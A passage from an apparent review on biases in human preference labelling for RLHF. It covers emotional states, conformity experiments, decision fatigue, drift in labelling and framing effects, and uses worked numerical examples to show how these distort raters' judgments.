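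Imhoff and Schmidt ran two laboratory experiments, with 84 and 86 students, roughly half of them women. The students listened to erotic or neutral stories, then answered questions about sexual behaviour and about other things people usually hold back from doing. The erotic stories made both men and women report more willingness to engage in the sexual behaviour but had no clear effect on the other answers, whereas random clicking should have affected both.

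Their analysis left out 16 students in the first experiment and 19 in the second because the students' reported arousal didn't match the story they had heard. Exclusions like these can distort a comparison between groups, as they did in the cooperation experiments. With everyone included, the effect remained in the first experiment but was no longer statistically significant in the second (p = 0.11).

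### When strong feelings do little, or help

Strong feelings have had much smaller effects on choices unrelated to them. Jahedi, Deck and Ariely (2016), in *Arousal and Economic Decision Making*, showed 144 men either sexually explicit or neutral pictures before each of 80 short tasks, and paid them according to one task picked at random. The explicit pictures had no clear effect on arithmetic, patience, gambles over losses or the choice between healthier and less healthy snacks.

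Two of their tasks did show a difference. In gambles over gains, the aroused men chose the option with the higher average payoff 61% of the time, compared with 51% for the others, though this result was borderline (p = 0.058). After seeing an irrelevant number, they were worse at estimating how many letters were in a grid, with 39% of their guesses close enough to earn money, compared with 44% for the others. The aroused men rated their arousal at only 2.7 out of 5 on average, so stronger arousal might have had larger effects. Jahedi and colleagues point out that the effects they found were mostly smaller than those of giving people something to memorise while they decide.

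Hunger may have improved choices in one task. In the Iowa Gambling Task, players draw cards from four decks and must discover that the two decks with the larger wins lose money overall. De Ridder, Kroese and colleagues (*Always Gamble on an Empty Stomach*, 2014) asked 30 students to fast overnight and gave half of them breakfast before the task. The hungry students drew an average of 33.4 of their last 60 cards from the two profitable decks, compared with 25.9 for those given breakfast. The proposed explanation is that hot states such as hunger make people rely on gut feelings, which help when a problem is too complicated to work out.

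In a second experiment, 50 women rated snacks either for how much they wanted them or for price. Those who rated how much they wanted the snacks drew an average of 28.9 cards from the good decks, and those who rated price drew 22.1. Half the decks were good, so someone drawing at random would average 30. Even the better group did not beat chance, which makes it hard to credit them with useful intuitions. Both experiments were also small.

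People can also underestimate a feeling just because the question is hypothetical. They usually name higher prices for things they want when they don't have to pay, but Kang and Camerer (2013), in *fMRI evidence of a hot-cold empathy gap*, found the opposite for things people want to avoid. In their study, 27 people bid between $0 and $4 for the right not to eat foods such as pigs' feet and canned oysters. The average bid was $1.63 when people only imagined having to eat the food and $1.92 when they might really have to.

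Kang and Camerer think people underestimate disgust more than they underestimate the pain of paying, so they bid more when they might really have to eat the food. But the imaginary round always came first, so seeing the same foods a second time could also have raised the bids. If their explanation is right, it matters for rating work, because raters usually have to imagine the situation a reply is meant to help with.

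### Leftover moods, anger, fear and stress

Psychologists call emotions integral when they are about the decision itself, and incidental when they are left over from something else, such as an argument on the way to work. Fear of an operation is integral to the decision whether to have it, and is relevant to that decision. Incidental emotions carry no information about the options, although people can mistake them for reactions to the options.

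People seem to correct for leftover moods more easily than for hunger or tiredness. Nordgren contrasts the failed attempts to imagine tiredness with a 1983 study by Schwarz and Clore, in which a mood caused by the weather stopped affecting people's judgments once they became aware of its source. A rater who realises that the rain is making every reply look worse may be able to allow for it, but most leftover moods probably go unnoticed.

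A classroom experiment on embarrassment provided early evidence for an empathy gap with fear. Van Boven, Loewenstein and Dunning (2005) asked students whether they would perform a mime in front of the class a week later for a small payment. When the day came, far fewer were willing than had predicted. The students feared the performance itself, so their fear was directly relevant to the decision.

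Anger and fear are both negative emotions, but they can push judgments in opposite directions. Lerner and Keltner (2001), in *Fear, Anger, and Risk*, found that fearful people saw more danger and made more cautious choices, while angry people were more optimistic and more willing to take risks. An angry rater might therefore accept a reply that plays down a medical risk, and a frightened rater might reject it. This is a guess, since the experiments didn't involve judging written advice.

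Acute stress seems to have a small effect on choices on average. *Effects of Stress on Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Starcke and Brand, 2016) combined 32 datasets from 1,829 people who made choices after a stressful or neutral laboratory experience. Stressed people took more risks and pursued rewards more, but the average difference was only 0.17 standard deviations. A few minutes of laboratory stress is also a poor stand-in for months of upsetting work.

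### Calm raters and distressed users

The projection-bias formula describes how people predict their own tastes, but they may use the same shortcut to predict other people's. In a 2003 experiment that Mazachowsky and colleagues describe, people who had just exercised, compared with people who had not yet exercised, expected lost hikers to be more bothered by thirst.

Suppose reassurance is worth 2 to a calm person and 10 to the woman whose partner has left. With α at 0.5, a calm rater would estimate its value to her at 6. If the rater thinks practical suggestions are worth 7 to her, the rater will choose the more practical reply, although she would have preferred the reassuring one. Whether her wishes that night should count for more than her own calmer view is a separate question.

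Telling the rater to imagine being the woman might not help much, since the same request did little for the students judging the tired mother. The rater might also be too harsh. If the woman mentions that she sent her former partner twenty angry messages, a calm rater may think a reply that scolds her is fair.

A distressed rater could make the opposite mistake. If a calm user asks for help with a resignation letter, the rater might value reassurance at 6 when the user values it at 2. In the formula, the error comes from the mismatch between the rater's state and the user's, so hiring only calm raters would help with the resignation letter but not with the woman's message.

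But distress may not affect all of a rater's judgments. The sexual arousal experiments mostly found changes in answers about sex, so a distressed rater might compare two pieces of code much as usual. Distress also wouldn't necessarily help a rater understand the woman. If it works like hunger and tiredness, someone shaken by a violent video may understand loneliness no better than a calm person would.

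### Raters' exposure to disturbing material

Some people who label data for AI companies do work that is likely to distress them. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) reviews research and press reports on content moderation and safety labelling, where workers decide whether posts or model outputs are harmful. These sources describe workers who repeatedly see violent and abusive material, have high daily workloads and limited mental health support, and are pressured to keep working while distressed.

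There is less evidence about people who compare chatbot replies. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest two ways they could experience the same strain. Vendors may move workers between safety labelling and preference comparisons, so distress from one job carries over into the other. The comparisons can also be upsetting, because some prompts concern self-harm, abuse or violence. Public sources rarely show how many people do both jobs or what each person has seen.

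They propose that strained raters gradually come to favour replies that comfort and validate the user immediately and leave advice for later. They expect this mainly with prompts about distress, loneliness or loss, and hardly at all with neutral questions. In the invented example, this shift would favour reply B. They use made-up values to model mathematically how the shift could reach a trained model, and they write that the size of any effect in real systems has yet to be measured.

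Other research on labelling has paid little attention to temporary states like these. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) lists mood, motivation and fatigue among the causes of labelling errors, but notes that most papers consider only the kind of annotator, the kind of question and the correct answer.

Studying finished models won't settle whether distressed raters affected them. A model that comforts users too readily might have learned this from distressed raters, or its developer might have wanted a warm product. The most direct evidence would come from individual raters' records, including what they had seen, how long they had worked and when they took breaks. But a rater who favours comforting replies after a run of disturbing prompts might be responding to the prompts rather than to a change in their own state. An experiment could separate these explanations by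 showing some raters disturbing material and others neutral material, then asking all of them to compare the same pairs of replies.

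## How other people's opinions change judgments

Even a calm rater with plenty of time might pick the warmer reply to the distressed woman after seeing that three colleagues picked it. The rater may think the colleagues noticed something he or she missed, or may not want to be the odd one out. Deutsch and Gerard, in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), gave these two causes the names psychologists still use. Informational influence is accepting what other people say as evidence about reality, and normative influence is conforming to what they expect, usually to win approval or avoid ridicule.

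Yielding to informational influence is often reasonable. Suppose a rater and three colleagues are each right about 70% of the time on such comparisons and judge independently. The rater leans towards A, but all three colleagues chose B. One colleague's vote cancels the rater's own, and the other two leave odds of (0.7 / 0.3)², or about 5.4 to 1, that B is better, so the rater should switch. But if two of the colleagues copied the first, there is only one independent judgment on each side and the rater has no reason to switch.

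Giving in to normative influence can also be sensible for a rater who needs to keep a job, but it makes the label less useful because it no longer records what the rater thinks.

People may conform because they fear disapproval (normative influence) or because they learn from what others said (informational influence). Collecting answers privately helps to separate these causes. People whose answers can't be traced to them have little disapproval to fear but can still learn from others, so any conformity that remains should be mostly informational.

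### The line experiments

*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes the best-known experiments on conformity. Groups of seven to nine male students said aloud which of three lines matched a standard line. All but one student in each group worked for the experimenter and gave the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 trials. The real participant heard nearly all of their answers before giving his own. The wrong lines were off by at least three quarters of an inch. People judging alone made mistakes less than 1% of the time, but the 123 participants made errors on 36.8% of the trials in which the group was wrong. About a quarter of the participants never agreed with the group's wrong answer.

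A single opponent had little effect (3.6% errors), two had more (13.6%), and three had nearly as much as any larger group (31.8%). One ally who answered correctly cut errors to a quarter of the usual level. A dissenter whose answers were further from the truth than the majority's still reduced errors to 9%, so having someone else disagree with the majority seems to have mattered more than having someone else answer correctly.

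In interviews afterwards, some participants said they had decided that the group was right and they were wrong, which is informational influence. Others thought they must have some defect and tried to hide it. A few had gone along with the group to please the experimenter ("not to spoil your results").

Deutsch and Gerard repeated the experiment with 101 students in New York, each grouped with three others. In the anonymous version, students sat behind partitions and answered by pressing buttons. The table shows the average number of errors students made in the 24 judgments where the others were wrong.

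| Condition | Errors out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Face to face | 7.08 |
| Anonymous | 5.92 |
| Anonymous, with a prize for the most accurate groups | 12.47 |
| Anonymous, own answer first written on an erasable pad | 3.90 |
| Anonymous, own answer first written on a sheet of paper | 1.37 |

Anonymity removed only about a sixth of the errors, but many students hadn't realised that nobody could identify their answers, so this doesn't establish that informational influence caused most of the errors. The increase in errors when groups could win a prize for accuracy is evidence of normative influence. Because the prize went to whole groups, students who thought the others were wrong also felt an obligation to them. Seven of the 15 students in this condition mentioned such an obligation without being asked, and none of the anonymous students without a prize did. The prize also gave students a reason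 to think that the others were trying hard, so some of the increase may have come from informational influence.

Students followed the others more when they judged the lines from memory, as expected if uncertainty makes other people's answers more useful. Those who began with the memory trials also made more errors over the whole session (5.71 versus 4.12), which suggests that people who give in early on hard questions keep giving in on easier ones.

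Other comparisons of public and private answers give different estimates of how much privacy reduces conformity. In Asch's (1956) *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, 14 students wrote their answers while the group spoke aloud, and errors fell to 12.5%, a third of the usual rate. But these students had arrived "late" and weren't part of the group's procedure, which may also have reduced the pressure on them. Bond and Smith's (1996) *Culture and Conformity* combined 133 line experiments with 4,627 participants in 17 countries and found no significant difference between studies in which the majority learned the participant's answer and those in which it didn't. This is a weak test, because only 14 of the 133 kept the answer hidden. Normative influence clearly exists, but how much of the conformity in these experiments it explains is uncertain.

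Bond and Smith found an average error rate of 29%, and 25% in the closest replications of Asch's procedure. People conformed less to a majority from a group they didn't belong to. Conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s, and it was higher in countries whose cultures put more weight on the group. A labelling team in one country may therefore need different safeguards from a team in another.

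### Payment and political opinions

Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, still found the effect. They tested 210 people on the University of Bern campus, each with five confederates who gave wrong answers on six of ten line tasks. Participants made errors on 33% of those six tasks. A second group, who earned one Swiss franc for every correct answer, made errors on 25%. One franc is a small sum, so a larger reward might have reduced errors further.

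Paying for accuracy doesn't always reduce conformity. In an experiment by Baron and colleagues that Franzen and Mader review, a cash reward roughly halved conformity when an eyewitness task was easy but increased it when the task was hard. Informational influence can explain both results, because people who want to be right should rely on others only when they can't see well themselves. Choosing between two sympathetic replies is more like the hard task, so a bonus for accuracy might make raters look harder for clues to what others think.

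Franzen and Mader also asked five political questions, such as whether Swiss trade unions should have more power. The confederates all said yes to a question in some sessions and all said no in others. On the union question, 72% of participants said yes when the confederates had said yes, compared with 29% when the confederates had said no. The average gap across the five questions was 38 percentage points. If nobody deliberately went against the group, about 38% of the answers depended on what the group had said.

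Participants answered publicly, so the experiment can't show whether anyone changed their mind. The questions were also general, and participants may seldom have thought about them, so some answers may reflect constructed preferences or non-attitudes. Similarly, a rater who has no view about two replies has no opinion of their own to weigh against a colleague's.

Personality tests would be a poor way to find independent raters. Franzen and Mader measured several traits, including intelligence, self-esteem and the need for approval, but only openness to experience was clearly linked to conformity across the whole sample.

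### Visible ratings and shared estimates

People also follow strangers they can't see. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) ran an experiment on a news site where users vote comments up or down. It covered 101,281 comments over five months, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*. The researchers up-voted 4,049 randomly chosen comments as soon as they appeared and down-voted 1,942.

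The false up-vote made the next vote 32% more likely to be positive, and comments that received it ended with scores 25% higher on average than comments given no false vote. The false down-vote had no lasting effect on average, because other users tended to correct it. Random assignment made it possible to separate the effect of the false up-vote from the tendency of good comments to attract up-votes.

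In *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (2013), Taylor reports that false votes changed the proportion of up-votes within the same groups of users, so at least part of the effect was a change in how people judged. The false votes also attracted more voting, but Taylor reports little evidence that early up-votes drew in more generous voters instead of changing opinions.

Sharing numerical estimates can make individuals more accurate without helping the group. In *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, people in groups of six guessed a proportion over three rounds and interacted between rounds. The median error fell from 11.9 to 10.0 and then to 9.8 on a scale of 100. This drop alone does not show that the group as a whole became more accurate.

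Suppose the true answer is 100 and six people guess 60, 70, 80, 90, 110 and 130. Their average is 90, and the typical guess is off by about 23. After seeing the average, everyone moves halfway towards it. The new guesses are 75, 80, 85, 90, 100 and 110, which are off by only about 13 on average. But the group's average is still 90. The guesses have bunched together around the wrong value, and someone who saw only the second round would be too confident in that value. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes the same danger in real crowds that start out biased.

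Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect of social influence on a group's judgment depends on how the first guesses are distributed and how much a few central people dominate the exchange. If the most influential person is right, the group's judgment improves.

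### Pressure from the person asking

Asch's participants who didn't want to spoil the results showed what researchers now call a demand effect, in which people adjust their answers to what they think the researcher wants. In socially desirable answering, people instead adjust their answers to look good. For example, a rater who finds reply A more honest might pick B to avoid seeming cold. Acquiescence, or agreeing to please, matters most when a question invites a yes, such as "Is this reply helpful?"

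de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, measured demand effects by creating them on purpose. They led some participants to believe that the researchers hoped for a high answer and others that they hoped for a low one. As long as these hints are stronger than whatever participants would have guessed by themselves, the answer without any demand effect should lie between the two averages. Across 11 standard tasks, the bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations, and the researchers concluded that typical demand effects are probably modest.

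De Quidt and colleagues ran seven preregistered experiments with about 19,000 people. Most were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), according to a World Bank blog post. MTurk is a marketplace for small online tasks where developers also buy labels. But the experimental tasks measured things like patience and willingness to take risks, and none involved judging a piece of writing.

A modest effect can still matter in a large dataset. For example, two replies might be equally good, with raters' preferences between them normally distributed. If raters believed the developer wanted warmth, and this shifted their preferences by 0.13 standard deviations toward the warmer reply, they would choose it in about 55% of comparisons. Over 10,000 labels, the warmer reply would get roughly 1,000 more votes than the other.

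Raters may also have more reason to please than people in a one-off experiment, since the company asking for the judgment may decide whether they get more work. This makes instructions harder to write, because explaining the purpose of a question should reduce misunderstandings but also gives raters a better idea of which answer the company hopes for. In a survey of MTurk workers, 69.1% wanted to know the purpose of a question when they found it confusing (Huang, Fleisig and Klein, 2023, *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*).

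### How the pressure reaches raters

The simplest way other people's opinions change judgments is through pay. On MTurk, a requester (the person or company that posts a task) can reject finished work. The worker then gets no pay, and the rejection lowers an approval rate that requesters use to decide who may take later tasks. Some researchers recommend admitting only workers with an approval rate of at least 99%. At that threshold, a worker with 100 completed tasks can have only one rejection and still qualify. Workers surveyed by Huang and colleagues thought a minimum of 93.6% was reasonable, on average, and complained about unexplained rejections.

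Huang and colleagues found that workers adapt to quality checks other than rejection in ways that defeat the checks' purpose. For example, 41.5% said that when a task has a minimum response time, they fill the extra time with other things. The researchers didn't test whether fear of rejection changes labels.

Raters may respond similarly to a check that compares each of them with the majority. Suppose a rater is certain that reply A is better but expects 70% of the other raters to choose B. If a 10-cent bonus depends on matching the majority of a large group, choosing B is the best way to earn it, regardless of the rater's own opinion. If all the raters expect the others to prefer the longer reply, they can all earn the bonus by choosing it, and the developer would see excellent agreement even if none of them thinks that reply is better.

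Experiments give some support to the idea that pay can increase conformity, although they don't all agree. *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* found more conformity in an estimation task when people earned money individually than when they shared a collective payoff. In Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, a group prize raised conformity compared with no prize. Bhanot and Williamson, whose study Franzen and Mader describe, showed 391 MTurk workers the most popular answer to each of 60 trivia questions, and the workers chose that answer more often when they were paid for correct answers. This last setup is close to a labelling tool that displays earlier labels, and the result suggests that combining an accuracy bonus with a visible majority is a bad idea if the developer wants independent opinions.

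A supervisor's correction combines information with social pressure, because the supervisor may know the guidelines better and may also be able to end the rater's contract. One way to test which matters more is to see whether the rater still follows the correction on items the supervisor will never check, as a rater who has learned from it should.

### Suggested labels from an AI

An AI's suggested label can exert normative influence if the vendor compares raters with the AI, or if accepting the label takes one click and disagreeing requires a written explanation. Without such pressures, its influence seems purely informational, because a program can't ridicule anyone. Deutsch and Gerard made this point in 1955 with an imaginary measuring instrument that contradicts a person's judgment of two lines.

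Experts follow AI suggestions too. Rosbach and colleagues found that, even without a timer, pathology experts' estimates moved on average about halfway from their earlier values to the AI's. Some of this movement may be ordinary inconsistency, since people rarely give the same estimate twice.

Deferring to an AI can raise a rater's accuracy and still defeat the purpose of asking a person. Suppose an AI labels 80% of items correctly, and a rater working alone labels 70% correctly, whether or not the AI is right about the same item. Alone, the rater would catch 70% of the AI's mistakes. If the rater accepts the AI's label half the time without checking, the rater's overall accuracy rises to 75%, but the rater catches only 35% of the AI's mistakes. Shi and colleagues also found higher overall accuracy alongside fewer caught mistakes in safety ratings.

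Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the labels are for. A developer who only wants more correct labels gains five percentage points, but would gain ten by using the AI alone. If the goal is for people to find the AI's mistakes, the developer loses half the benefit of using them.

### Why agreement can mislead

Developers often treat agreement between raters as a sign of quality, which makes sense only if the raters judged independently. Suppose three raters label each item, each is right 70% of the time, and the final label is the majority's choice. The first rater always works alone. The other two work alone, copy the first rater's label half the time, or always copy it.

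| Second and third raters | Average agreement between two raters | Final label correct | All three agree | Correct when all three agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work alone | 58% | 78% | 37% | 93% |
| Copy half the time | 76% | 72% | 63% | 80% |
| Always copy | 100% | 70% | 100% | 70% |

As copying increases, the dataset looks more reliable but becomes less accurate. When everyone copies, the developer pays three raters but gets only one independent opinion. Discarding disputed items doesn't fix this, as the last column shows. With independent raters, a unanimous label is right 93% of the time, so keeping only unanimous labels works well. With constant copying, the same filter removes nothing because every label is unanimous.

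Copying also hides how close two replies are in quality. If independent raters split two to one, the developer learns that the replies may be nearly equal, and a reward model could reflect this with a small gap between their scores. Three identical labels produced by copying suggest instead that one reply is clearly better.

### When discussion helps

Raters can still benefit from talking to each other. Low agreement can result from real mistakes, such as misreading the guidelines or missing a false claim. Vendors hold calibration sessions, in which raters label the same items and compare their reasons, partly to correct these errors. If one rater points out that a reply promises something nobody could know, the others can check this and may change their labels for a good reason. If they saw only that rater's vote, they would have no reasoning to check.

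It is still difficult to distinguish persuasion from social pressure. In a small study by Mallinson and Hatemi that Franzen and Mader describe, 38% of people changed their opinion on a local political issue after a face-to-face discussion, compared with 8% of those who only read information that contradicted their view. The discussion may have contained better arguments, or people may have found it harder to disagree in person.

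Calibration is safest when raters can check their judgments against a fact or a clear rule, and riskier for questions of tone. If half the raters think the distressed woman needs comfort and the other half think she needs practical help, a calibration session that ends in agreement has probably removed a real difference of opinion.

Having raters record their own labels before the discussion would at least preserve the difference. Deutsch and Gerard's results suggest that it would also make raters harder to sway, since students who first wrote an answer on paper almost stopped following the group. But in that experiment the group was wrong whenever it disagreed with the student, so students were always right to keep their own answer. In a calibration session the group is sometimes right, and a rater who has already committed to an answer may be slower to admit a mistake.

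## How tiredness and long sessions change judgments

A rater who reaches the distressed woman's message at the end of a long shift might judge replies to it differently than in the morning. Tiredness is the obvious reason, but boredom, practice and a drifting standard can also change labels over a session, and they call for different remedies.

A tired rater finds careful reading harder and needs rest. A bored rater could still read carefully but no longer wants to, and may recover by switching to another kind of prompt. Practice makes people faster, often without making their judgments worse, so slowing down a practised rater may not help. A rater's standards drift when the items they have already seen change what looks good to them. After fifty gushing replies, for example, a slightly less gushing one might seem restrained. Rest wouldn't fix that, but looking again at a few reference examples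 might.

Qarout, Checco and Demartini (2016), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance and Order on Crowdsourced Relevance Judgments*, found that the order in which people see documents can change how they judge them. They asked groups of 20 online workers to judge whether 30 documents were relevant to a topic. When only three were relevant, workers who saw those three first had the highest precision, meaning the share of documents they marked relevant that really were. Workers who saw them last had the lowest precision and wrongly accepted many of the irrelevant documents, perhaps because they had no good example to compare with. Tiredness can't explain the difference, because everyone judged the same number of documents. When half the documents were relevant, order had no clear effect.

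### Satisficing and its traces

Tired and bored raters, like hurried ones, can save effort by satisficing. This tends to show up in the data as faster answers, repeated answers and fewer distinctions, for example when a rater uses only two points of a seven-point scale.

All three can also have innocent causes. Practice speeds people up, similar items deserve similar answers, and a rater who has learned the guidelines may rightly stop using a category. Even a careful rater produces runs of identical labels. If items arrive in random order and the rater uses each label i with a steady probability pᵢ, then

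average run length = 1 / (1 − Σpᵢ²)

where Σpᵢ² is the chance that two labels picked at random are the same. A rater who picks the left reply half the time will have runs of 2 on average. One who picks it 70% of the time will have runs of about 2.4. Longer runs may therefore mean only that one label has become more common.

### The rise and fall of decision fatigue

Decision fatigue is the idea that making many decisions wears people down and pushes them towards easier choices. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) made the idea famous with a study of 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges, mostly on parole requests. The judges heard 14 to 35 cases a day, with two meal breaks. Prisoners won about 65% of cases at the start of a session and almost none at the end, and the rate returned to about 65% after a break. Danziger and colleagues suggested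 that worn-out judges keep to the status quo, which leaves the prisoner in jail.

Critics doubted that early and late cases were alike. *Beware the Lure of Narratives* (Chatziathanasiou, 2022) describes a reply by Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard, who interviewed court staff and learned that prisoners without a lawyer usually came last in a session. These prisoners win less often, so approvals would fall during a session even if judges never tired. The original researchers answered that the decline remained after they controlled for legal representation, but they didn't report how much it shrank.

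Another explanation works even if cases arrive in random order. *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (Glöckner, 2016) simulated a tireless judge who takes a break instead of starting a case that would overrun the session. Favourable rulings took longer in the real data (7.4 minutes against 5.2), so they are less likely to fit into the time left. In one simulation, 36% of cases were favourable. With five minutes left, 12% of the favourable cases would fit, compared with 46% of the unfavourable ones, so only about 13% of the cases that fit would be favourable. The postponed cases then raise the approval rate at the start of the next session.

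This requires someone to guess how long a case will take, perhaps from the thickness of the file. Without such guesses, the simulated decline was much smaller and appeared only when Glöckner copied features of the original study, such as leaving out the last 5% of cases in each session.

Two of the original researchers later studied the same setting with new data. In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) analysed 804 rulings, including the last cases in each session, and found that approvals fell from about 60% to about 30%. Having a lawyer didn't explain the decline, and they saw little sign that time management was the main cause. Some decline therefore looks real, but it is about half the size first reported, and the data don't establish whether tiredness, hunger or mood produced it.

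The evidence is weaker for ego depletion, the theory behind the original explanation, which holds that self-control and hard choices use up a limited mental resource. Glöckner cites a replication by 23 laboratories, with 2,142 participants, that found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations, which was not reliably different from zero. An earlier meta-analysis estimated the effect at between −0.10 and 0.25 after correcting for publication bias. The original parole decline was equivalent to 1.96 standard deviations. Real work may deplete people more than laboratory tasks do, but the difference would have to be very large to explain that decline.

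### Tired nurses and fresh nurses

Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, found a better comparison on Sweden's medical advice line, where nurses rate how urgently each caller needs care. In the early afternoon, some nurses are finishing a morning shift while others have just started, and callers reach them in nearly random order. The nurses finishing a shift had worked 6.5 hours on average and taken about 26 calls, compared with 0.6 hours and about four calls for those who had just started. A journal approved the analysis plan before the researchers had access to the data.

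Researchers expected tired nurses to give higher urgency ratings and to fall back more often on their own most common rating for that type of call. Across 9,648 calls, the tired nurses' urgency ratings were only 0.05 standard deviations higher, and their odds of giving their usual rating were 7% higher. Neither difference was clearly distinguishable from zero, and both were in the opposite direction in a second comparison, of calls just before and just after a break.

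Andersson and colleagues report that their results were at least 22 times as likely if tiredness had no effect as under the alternative they tested. But that alternative treated even enormous effects as plausible, which makes a small effect look like none. The estimates are a better guide. They rule out an effect anywhere near as large as the parole decline, but tired nurses' urgency ratings could still be up to 0.10 standard deviations higher.

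In the same records, nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls around 8 a.m. and 21.1% around midnight. People who call at midnight probably have different problems from those who call in the morning, so using time of day as a measure of tiredness could create a false fatigue effect.

Some research in finance does support decision fatigue. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* lists a study of 605,835 earnings forecasts, in which analysts became less accurate as they issued more forecasts in a day. The nurses had software that guided them through each call and a patient on the line who might be seriously ill. A rater comparing chatbot replies usually has neither, and so may be more tempted to satisfice.

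### Measured drift in labelling

In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students label the sentiment of about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. There were five labels, so two students chose the same one about 94% of the time at first and 68% at the end.

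Runs of identical labels also grew longer, averaging 1.4 to 1.5 labels in the training batch and 1.7 to 1.9 in the last two batches. The increase was clear for two students and weak for the third. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret it as a sign of labelling on autopilot, but it is weak evidence by itself because a change in a student's mix of labels could also lengthen runs. The mix in the finished dataset (15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral) would give runs of about 1.6 by chance, and a shift to 10% positive, 30% negative and 60% neutral would raise that to about 1.9.

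The students sped up mostly early on, while agreement was still high, which looks more like practice than fatigue. Their typical time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 by the sixth batch. Agreement fell most sharply, from 0.82 to 0.64, in the fifth batch, when tests and assignment deadlines were piling up at their university.

The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the students labelled a tweet. Agreement was 0.98 for the 901 tweets that all three labelled within a minute of each other, and 0.65 for those they labelled more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people working at the same time have similar energy levels and interpret borderline cases similarly.

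The labelling tool hid the students' answers from one another, but three students reached the same tweet within a minute of each other 901 times, so they may well have been sitting together. If they discussed the tweets, that would have inflated their early agreement, and the later fall in agreement might have little to do with tiredness.

Three people are too few to show which explanation is right. Thousands of tweets make the results fairly precise for these students but provide little evidence about raters in general. If each person's runs were as likely to lengthen as to shorten, at least two of the three would show lengthening half the time.

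A much larger study, *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016), followed MTurk workers for up to nine months and found almost no decline in accuracy. The table covers workers who completed at least 100 tasks and compares their accuracy at the beginning and end of their time on the job.

| Task | Workers | Accuracy at start | Accuracy at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
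| Writing questions and answers about images | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking other workers' answers | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

Workers who checked answers also became about 25% faster, again without losing accuracy. But measuring accuracy did not reveal all the satisficing (doing just enough to get by). About 7% of the people describing images and 2% of those writing questions repeated phrases that would fit almost any picture, so their work was correct but not very informative. A rater who picks the acceptable reply every time without noticing how the two replies differ could also pass an accuracy check.

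The workers could also stop whenever they felt tired, which a contractor on a fixed shift can't do. Many left readily in a separate experiment, in which Hata and colleagues told some workers that they needed to pass 96% of recent attention checks and showed them their scores. Of 267 such workers, 200 stopped once their score fell below the threshold. Comparing the beginning and end of several months is also weak evidence about judgments in the eighth hour of a day.

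### Separating tiredness from its rivals

Simulations can't show whether tiredness affects labels. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* tested a system that assigns questions to simulated annotators according to their past accuracy, mood and fatigue, and the system reduced errors. But the simulation assumed that fatigue worsened performance by 2% or 4%, so it only shows what a developer might gain if that were true.

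An experiment with real raters should start by giving each rater the comparisons in a different random order, so that late items are on average no harder, longer or more upsetting than early ones. Practice and drifting standards could still explain changes in later judgments, because both build up during a session, as tiredness does.

Hidden repeats, which are pairs of replies that a rater sees twice without warning, can show what has changed. The rater might see some pairs twice in the first hour and others twice in the last. If each judgment has an independent chance e of being a slip, the two answers match with probability

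(1 − e)² + e²

They match 82% of the time when e is 10% and 68% of the time when it is 20%. About 150 repeated pairs in each period, spread over many raters, would give the developer roughly an 80% chance of detecting a change this large.

Consistency can mislead, because a tired rater who always picks the longer reply is perfectly consistent. Some pairs should therefore appear both early and late in a session. If raters switch from the plain reply to the warm one more often than the reverse, their late labels favour warmth more than their early ones.

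Randomly assigning breaks helps to identify why judgments change during a long session. The labelling software could give a random half of the raters a rest before the last hour and ask the others to continue. Raters shouldn't choose when to stop, since Glöckner's explanation of the parole rulings depends on the judges having controlled their own breaks. If rested raters return to their morning pattern, the cause is probably tiredness or boredom, because the effects of practice and a learned standard should mostly persist after a short rest. A third group could switch to a different but equally demanding task. If this helped as much as resting, boredom would be the better explanation.

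Dropout could still hide a decline in accuracy. Suppose half the raters are right 90% of the time when fresh and 85% when tired, while the other half go from 70% to 65%. If everyone stays, average accuracy falls from 80% to 75%. If all the weaker raters leave before the last hour, it appears to rise from 80% to 85%, although everyone got worse. Comparing raters with their own earlier work would reveal the five-point fall among those who stayed. Paying a bonus for finishing the session would keep more of the weaker raters in the experiment.

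## How wording, order and layout shape the answer

Small changes to a question or to the screen it appears on can change a rater's answer, even when the rater is calm, rested and working alone. Suppose a rater has to pick the better reply to the distressed woman in one version of a task, and the worse reply in another. With only two replies, both versions should give the same ranking. But "better" may lead the rater to look for strengths and notice reply B's warmth, while "worse" may lead the same rater to look for faults and notice B's unfounded promise.

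### The disease problem

The classic example of a framing effect is a problem that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. They asked students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people if nobody acted. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, with a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. Another group chose between the same outcomes described as deaths. Either 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option.

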